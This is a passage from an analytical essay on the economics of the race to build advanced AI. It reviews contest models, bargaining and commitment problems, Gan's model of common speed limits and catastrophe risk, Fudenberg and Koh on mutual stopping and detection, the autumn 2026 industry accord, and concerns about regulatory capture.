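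Anthropic's finances are ambiguous evidence on whether AI developers spend as the model predicts. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A risk-neutral contestant whose prize was the universe would spend everything it could usefully spend. But Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion are about six times its cash, and it can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors supply more money, so it has staked a good deal on continued success.

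The people who control a company may also have different goals from its investors. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run it indefinitely through a special class of share. If a few founders had linear values, the company could compete for distant resources even if its shareholders did not value those resources.

The prospectus shows that Anthropic takes the possibility of a self-reinforcing lead seriously. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. That belief gives it a reason to race, but an ordinary company afraid of losing its customers would have the same reason.

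States mainly value security. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as two players who would both grow fastest by cooperating. In the simplest version, each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both end up worse off than if they cooperated. The possibility of decisive new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes this worse, though shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

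If governments wanted the reachable universe as well as security, they would probably be spending much more. Sytsma considers AI investment of between 0.3 and 10 per cent of national income, and likens the upper end to wartime mobilisation. The four companies' $730 billion is about 0.7 per cent of a $100 trillion world economy. In the earlier example with two rivals, even rivals with a relative risk aversion of 5 staked 11 per cent of everything they owned, a much larger commitment than 11 per cent of one year's income.

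This comparison is only weak evidence about values, because governments may doubt that the prize exists, or something other than money may limit the race. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and a larger budget would not necessarily have helped. Still, neither companies nor states now act as though they were risk-neutral over cosmic resources.

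The two kinds of contestant could also merge. Carvalho expects that security concerns might turn the largest AI companies into partnerships with the state. A company that could have tolerated finishing second might then become part of a contestant for which second place is unacceptable.

### A model in which only the strongest enter

Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, modelled the race as a contest in which every team pays and only one can win. A team that spends x while its rivals spend y has this chance of winning:

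a × x/(b + x + y).

Here a is the highest chance of winning that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is for that team. Because of b, a team with a small budget may fail even without a rival, so there may be no winner.

Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning without losing money on average. If the prize is worth V, a team breaks even when its expected winnings, aV × x/(b + x + y), equal its spending, x, so total spending, x + y, equals aV − b. A team with a higher aV − b can therefore keep spending after a weaker team would start to lose money.

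If the prize is 100, the difficulty is 10 for both teams, and a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker, their limits are 40 and 30. The stronger team spends 40 and has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The weaker team's first dollar would then bring in 80 cents on average, so it spends nothing. If both teams had a = 0.5, both could take part, and any division of the 40 between them would be an equilibrium.

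The stronger team spends 40, its entire expected prize, even though no rival is active. This follows from the goal Naudé and Dimitri gave it, much as full dissipation followed from Posner's assumption of zero profit. If only the stronger team maximised profit, it would spend less and the weaker team would enter. In this example, the stronger team would spend 8 and the weaker team 22, and the weaker team would be about twice as likely to win. If both maximised profit, the stronger team would spend about 12 and the weaker team about 8.

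An intermediate prize raises spending. Suppose a team that fails to build a dominant AI can have at most a 50 per cent chance of building a lesser one worth 40. This adds 20 to the stronger team's limit, so it spends 60 instead of 40. Its chance of building the dominant AI rises only from 40 to 43 per cent, because research becomes less productive as spending rises.

The lesser prize matters more when the research is very hard. At a difficulty of 55, it raises the stronger team's limit from −5, where nobody would enter, to 15, where the race begins.

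Naudé and Dimitri suggested that governments offer intermediate prizes to steer research, but customers have provided them instead. People pay for AI that is useful but far from dominant, and this revenue supports investments that few companies could have justified by the hope of a final breakthrough alone. This is consistent with the model, but it does not prove that companies would have invested less without the revenue.

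Naudé and Dimitri's expectation of a small field has partly held. They thought about half a dozen teams could compete seriously. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues described a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic that newer open models had begun to challenge. However, patents were a poor guide to who would lead. Naudé and Dimitri's paper names Amazon, IBM and Google as the dominant patent applicants in machine learning, and Anthropic did not exist when the paper came out.

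The strict prediction that only the strongest team invests has failed. Companies that are three or six months behind keep spending, which makes sense if they want to make a profit rather than maximize their chance of winning, or if second place is also profitable. They may also expect to overtake the leader, since a team's true limit is much harder to know in a laboratory than in the model.

### Which contest this is

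The present race looks most like a series of Tullock contests among many of the same companies. Spending more improves a company's odds of having the best model for a few months but does not guarantee it, and companies close behind still earn money. The value at stake in each round, V, is how much more first place is worth than a nearby place, which is much less than the value of the whole market. An all-pay auction fits poorly because the largest spender does not always lead. The contest for the reachable universe also fits poorly, because it matches neither the companies' budgets nor what most of them appear to want.

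However, the same data centres would be useful in a race for a decisive lead, so a company can prepare for that race while serving customers. The current contests could turn into that race without a sudden jump in investment. Even with self-improving AI, Sytsma's runs that ended in a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to reach it, and such a gap starts small.

The most direct evidence of such a change would be a lead that widens in capability, hardware and use together, even as followers spend more to catch up. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast use expands, how much income is reinvested in hardware and how much the models improve through use. Comparisons of public models could miss the change if the leader kept its best systems for its own research.

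If a company withheld a safe and profitable AI system from customers so that it could improve the successor faster, that would be a sign that the winner-take-all model fits. The company would be giving up a certain prize for a better chance at a larger one. Another sign would be a company six months behind losing most of its value even while its sales were growing, which would suggest that investors expected a single winner.

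## Rules and bargains that reduce the loss

Rivals waste less when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. Suppose two risk-neutral rivals are each guaranteed a share s of the prize. The winner gets (1 − s)V and the loser gets sV, so they compete only for the difference, (1 − 2s)V, and their spending falls in proportion. With a prize of 100 and a guarantee of 20 each, the contested part is 60. In a Tullock contest at r = 1, each rival then spends 15 instead of 25 and expects a net gain of 35 instead of 25.

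If two rivals are each guaranteed half of a prize worth V, they have nothing to compete for, and each keeps V/2. If they compete for the whole prize instead, each has an even chance of winning V and spends V/4, so each expects to gain only V/4.

When the prize is the reachable universe, dividing it saves almost no spending. Two rivals with one unit each to spend and a prize of 10^20 units would still spend everything unless each was guaranteed a share within two parts in 10^20 of a half, and an exactly even split would save them only two units. The main benefit of splitting the prize without a race would be to protect it from catastrophe. In the earlier hazard model, two rivals who considered losing no better than catastrophe each had an 18 per cent chance of surviving and winning, whereas an even split without a race would give each of them half the prize for certain.

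### Trading instead of racing

Rivals who want different things can do better than an even split. Tomasik (2013) imagines a race for AI between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them (*Gains from Trade through Compromise*). Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from racing. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and species diversity than about the number of insects. If the welfarists removed 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, both sides might value the result at about 60.

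Unequal rivals can gain in the same way. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 80 from racing and the welfarists 20. Tomasik applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. With the trade-off he assumes, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists 34.

Some agents would rather gamble on getting all the resources than divide them. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that wants to build one huge happy brain and thinks the brain's value rises with the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, half of it is worth (M/2)², or M²/4, to this agent. An even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2.

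Tomasik compares the split with a gamble that uses up no resources, but a contest does use them up. Winning is worth M² to each of two such agents. In a Tullock contest at r = 1, each therefore spends resources worth M²/4 and expects a net gain of M²/2 − M²/4 = M²/4, the same as from the split. In an all-pay auction, their expected spending would add up to the full value and each would expect to gain nothing, so the split is better. The split would also beat the Tullock contest if value rose with some power of resources below 2.

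This comparison assumes that the agents can afford such outlays. Agents who own almost nothing compared with the prize cannot, so their spending hardly reduces what they expect to gain from a contest, and they would prefer a contest to a split. But if they compete by taking risks, each agent's 18 per cent chance of surviving and winning is worth 0.18M², less than the split's 0.25M². Their best option would be to toss a coin for everything, which is worth M²/2 and involves neither spending nor risk. However, the loser of the toss would have every reason to keep racing.

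### Promises that a winner can break

James Fearon examined a similar puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and resources, so two states that agree about their chances of winning should both prefer a settlement that reflects those chances. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might fight anyway. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't and have reason to exaggerate that strength, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a settlement.

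Disagreement about the odds can prevent a deal even when both sides are honest. If two rivals each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning and would spend the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize on fighting, each will insist on at least 60 per cent of the prize, and no division can satisfy both.

The commitment problem is worse in a race for a decisive advantage, because it remains even if the rivals agree about everything. Once one of them has won, nobody can make it share, so a rival that foresees this will stay in the race whatever its opponent promises.

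Robert Powell developed this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that bargaining can break down when power is about to shift far and fast, because the side that expects to become stronger cannot promise to hold back later and cannot give up enough in advance to compensate the other side. He also argued that the same problem explains fights over things that cannot be divided. Two sides could settle such a dispute by lottery, and lose less than they would in a war, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

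Advance payment cannot work when the prize is the reachable universe, because everything on Earth is a negligible part of it. Tomasik also doubts that a deal would hold once one faction controlled everything. He suggests dividing the universe before anyone sends out the first probes, and perhaps settling a mixture of factions in every galaxy so that they keep one another in check. Enforcing a deal later would be difficult, because a single round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take about 110 million years, and whoever controlled a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors.

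Bargains are more promising if both sides deliver while the race is still going on. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when technological supremacy is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

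### A common limit on speed

Rivals who cannot divide the prize might still agree to approach it more slowly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works through an example with three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A larger share ends the takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them hope to gain. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and each month's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, or about 2.5 over a year.

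| | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets one research share for all laboratories, at the level that maximizes their combined payoff. Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months by asking when a laboratory would accept one more month of delay. Waiting a month reduces the payoff by 0.25 per cent because the laboratories discount the future. Under a common rule, they accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025.

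A laboratory that waits alone slows only its own research, which accounts for a third of the hazard. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three laboratories would lower the hazard by at least 0.0075. Waiting alone also loses it ground in the contest, which raises this threshold to 0.083, or 33 times the threshold under the common rule. Racing laboratories therefore stop slowing down much sooner.

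The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total improvement under a common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count the full hazard of its own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The two causes reinforce each other because a laboratory that ignores most of the hazard it creates will accept more hazard for the same improvement in its odds.

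One laboratory's restraint achieves much less. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Most of this improvement comes from the laboratory's own cut, since the chance would fall to about 61 per cent even if the rivals stayed at 50 per cent. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

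Requiring more safety research also helps much less without a limit on speed. If every laboratory must use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5, the laboratories respond by raising their capability research to 75 per cent, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common limit on speed, the same amount of safety research would bring it to 4 per cent.

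Open publication would remove the race if every laboratory published each finding about capabilities immediately, because all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also bring arrival forward and add to the hazard for the whole industry, so the laboratory would weigh the two as under a common rule. Gan finds that the laboratories would choose the slow, coordinated pace without being forced to.

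Publication in practice falls short of this ideal. Laboratories release findings late, keep some of them private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from using the rest. Gan also treats catastrophe as a failure or loss of control, so his calculation leaves out people who might deliberately use published methods to do harm.

### What Gan's figures assume

All these numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and his model produces the other rows.

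Assuming a lower starting risk changes the explanation for why a common rule helps more than it changes the case for adopting one. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, and the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the improvement on average. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. His method fails for starting risks below about 12 per cent, because discounting and each laboratory's neglect of the hazard to others would be enough, even without the contest, to make the laboratories race faster than he assumed.

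The crucial assumption is that waiting produces safety knowledge. In the main example, each month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8 per cent. If waiting produced no such knowledge, it would only prolong the period of danger, and the laboratories would not slow down even under a common rule. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by building them should therefore expect much less from a speed limit.

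### When each can see the other stop

A speed limit needs an enforcer unless the rivals would keep to it anyway. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms would go without an enforcer. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, and it ends both firms' profits.

A firm gains from another month of progress if its profits grow by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster that month. Suppose a month's progress adds 3 per cent to its profits through a better product and another 5 per cent by taking customers from an evenly matched rival. The firm will continue until the monthly risk reaches 8 per cent. But the rival loses the 5 per cent that the firm gains, so the two firms together would do best to stop when the risk reaches 3 per cent.

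If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the 8 per cent point. Once the risk is that high, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. Stopping therefore ends the danger without giving the rival a lead. However, the leading firm always goes at least as far as it would if its rival had stayed at the start. Visibility thus prevents an endless race, but the firms can still take much more risk than is good for them.

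Delayed detection makes stopping first less attractive, because the firm that stops falls behind and the risk continues until its rival finds out. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If detection is faster, both always stop eventually, but they race for too long because each would like the other to stop first. This excess shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

If the firms trust each other to behave rationally, a delay in noticing that a rival has stopped can cause an endless race only if the delay is long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster each year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped.

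### How much trust it takes

Distrust is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. A rational firm then hesitates to stop, because it may fall behind for nothing. How it behaves depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be rational:

- With low trust, no rational firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together, but neither will go first. Both stopping at once and racing forever are equilibria.
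- With high trust, stopping first is worth the risk, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection can move the firms into a worse zone before it moves them into a better one. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks its rival has only an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If a firm needs three years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, trust is in the medium zone, and both may stop together. If it needs one year, trust is in the low zone. Each firm then loses little enough by waiting for proof that it would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it needs only six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon, and trust is in the high zone.

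An 8 per cent chance is enough here only because racing is so deadly. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, a firm that needed six months to notice a stop would gain from stopping first only if it thought its rival was at least about 19 per cent likely to be rational. A moderately risky race can therefore be harder to end than an almost certainly fatal one, because stopping first requires more trust in the rival.

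All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that persists after both firms have stopped, for example because the systems they built remain dangerous. In that case, firms hold back because of how fast the risk is growing rather than how large it is. Firms already facing a severe but steady risk have little future left to protect, so they accept more risk.

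### Pausing, resuming and hiding

Real laboratories can resume work after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this and adds safety research that advances at a steady rate. In the model, the firms are in danger only while the leading system is ahead of what that research can handle, so they could stay safe by matching its pace.

Whether firms keep to a safe pace depends on the hazard they would face by racing. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Two evenly matched firms cannot keep to a safe pace if the hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace themselves. Above 1, they can still pace themselves, but racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. If safety research advanced at nine-tenths of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore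 makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as making the technology safer.

Secrecy undermines restraint because a firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half the top speed and a firm hides its racing for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed. When the hazard is between the two thresholds, pacing survives only if rivals detect racing quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories to track systems that are not yet public.

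This advice seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that races become more dangerous as teams learn about one another's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain that the finding depends on what rivals learn. They cut corners if they discover that their capabilities are close, but compete less if they discover a large gap. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that even the slightest lead guarantees victory, which makes a close race as dangerous as possible.

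If luck also matters, public knowledge of both sides' strength can be safer than each side knowing only its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same paper, gives an example with two bitter rivals in which public knowledge is more dangerous only when a lead is fairly decisive. The ranking changes at the point where a lead equal to a tenth of a team's full safety effort wins about 65 per cent of the time. Ignorance of everyone's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as either, but a laboratory that tests its own systems cannot remain that ignorant.

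The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter too, each side relies partly on the other's caution and takes less care itself, so the danger rises.

Fudenberg and Koh's evaluators serve a different purpose from a public ranking of capabilities. A rival needs to know whether a laboratory is keeping to the agreed pace, but may not need to know exactly how capable the laboratory's systems are. An evaluator that reported only violations could help rivals trust each other's restraint without revealing how close the competition is.

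### The proposals of autumn 2026

The heads of leading AI companies describe their situation in much the same terms as these models. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

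In September, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

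On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models.

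Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. In his example, with 25 per cent spending on safety, the accord could still lower the risk by improving safety work. His calculation does not measure how well the audits would work. Audits could also build trust between the signatories, but the accord does not require the companies to publish the results.

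Amodei's call for a slower pace is closer to the remedy that follows from the models, because it targets speed directly. In Gan's example, a rule that binds every laboratory would slow the race, but a voluntary pledge would not last. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms may keep a safe pace without a rule if the danger is high enough and each firm quickly learns when the other speeds up. A law could bind every American laboratory, and evaluators inside the laboratories would shorten the time that one could race in secret.

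A short delay might achieve little. In Gan's example, slowing every laboratory by three months would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 per cent to about 68 per cent. The benefit would depend largely on how long the slowdown lasted and whether safety researchers could use the time. Gan's example also has no foreign competitors, whereas an American law would leave foreign laboratories free to catch up.

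### Who gains from a slower race

Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies that propose them. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could shield established firms and their profits.

Contest theory partly supports the critics. A permit to train advanced AI would be valuable, like the import licences Krueger studied, so companies would spend money to obtain permits and to shape the rules for granting them. Gan's common rule also sets the pace a cartel would choose, because it maximises the laboratories' combined payoff. That payoff excludes the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry. The best pace for the public could therefore be faster or slower.

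A rule can enrich established companies and still make everyone safer. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Keeping newcomers out would therefore reduce the risk while protecting the incumbents' profits. A company may support such a rule out of self-interest and still be right that it improves safety.

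The details of a rule are better evidence of whether it amounts to capture. A speed limit on the most advanced laboratories works against its supporters if they expected to pull further ahead. Requiring expensive tests from every developer, however far behind, would hurt small challengers most. An agreement among the companies themselves also raises questions under competition law, and Gan distinguishes limits on research speed and safety standards from agreements on prices or output. Open publication is hard to call capture because it would give no company a protected lead, but its benefits depend on rivals at home and abroad publishing too.
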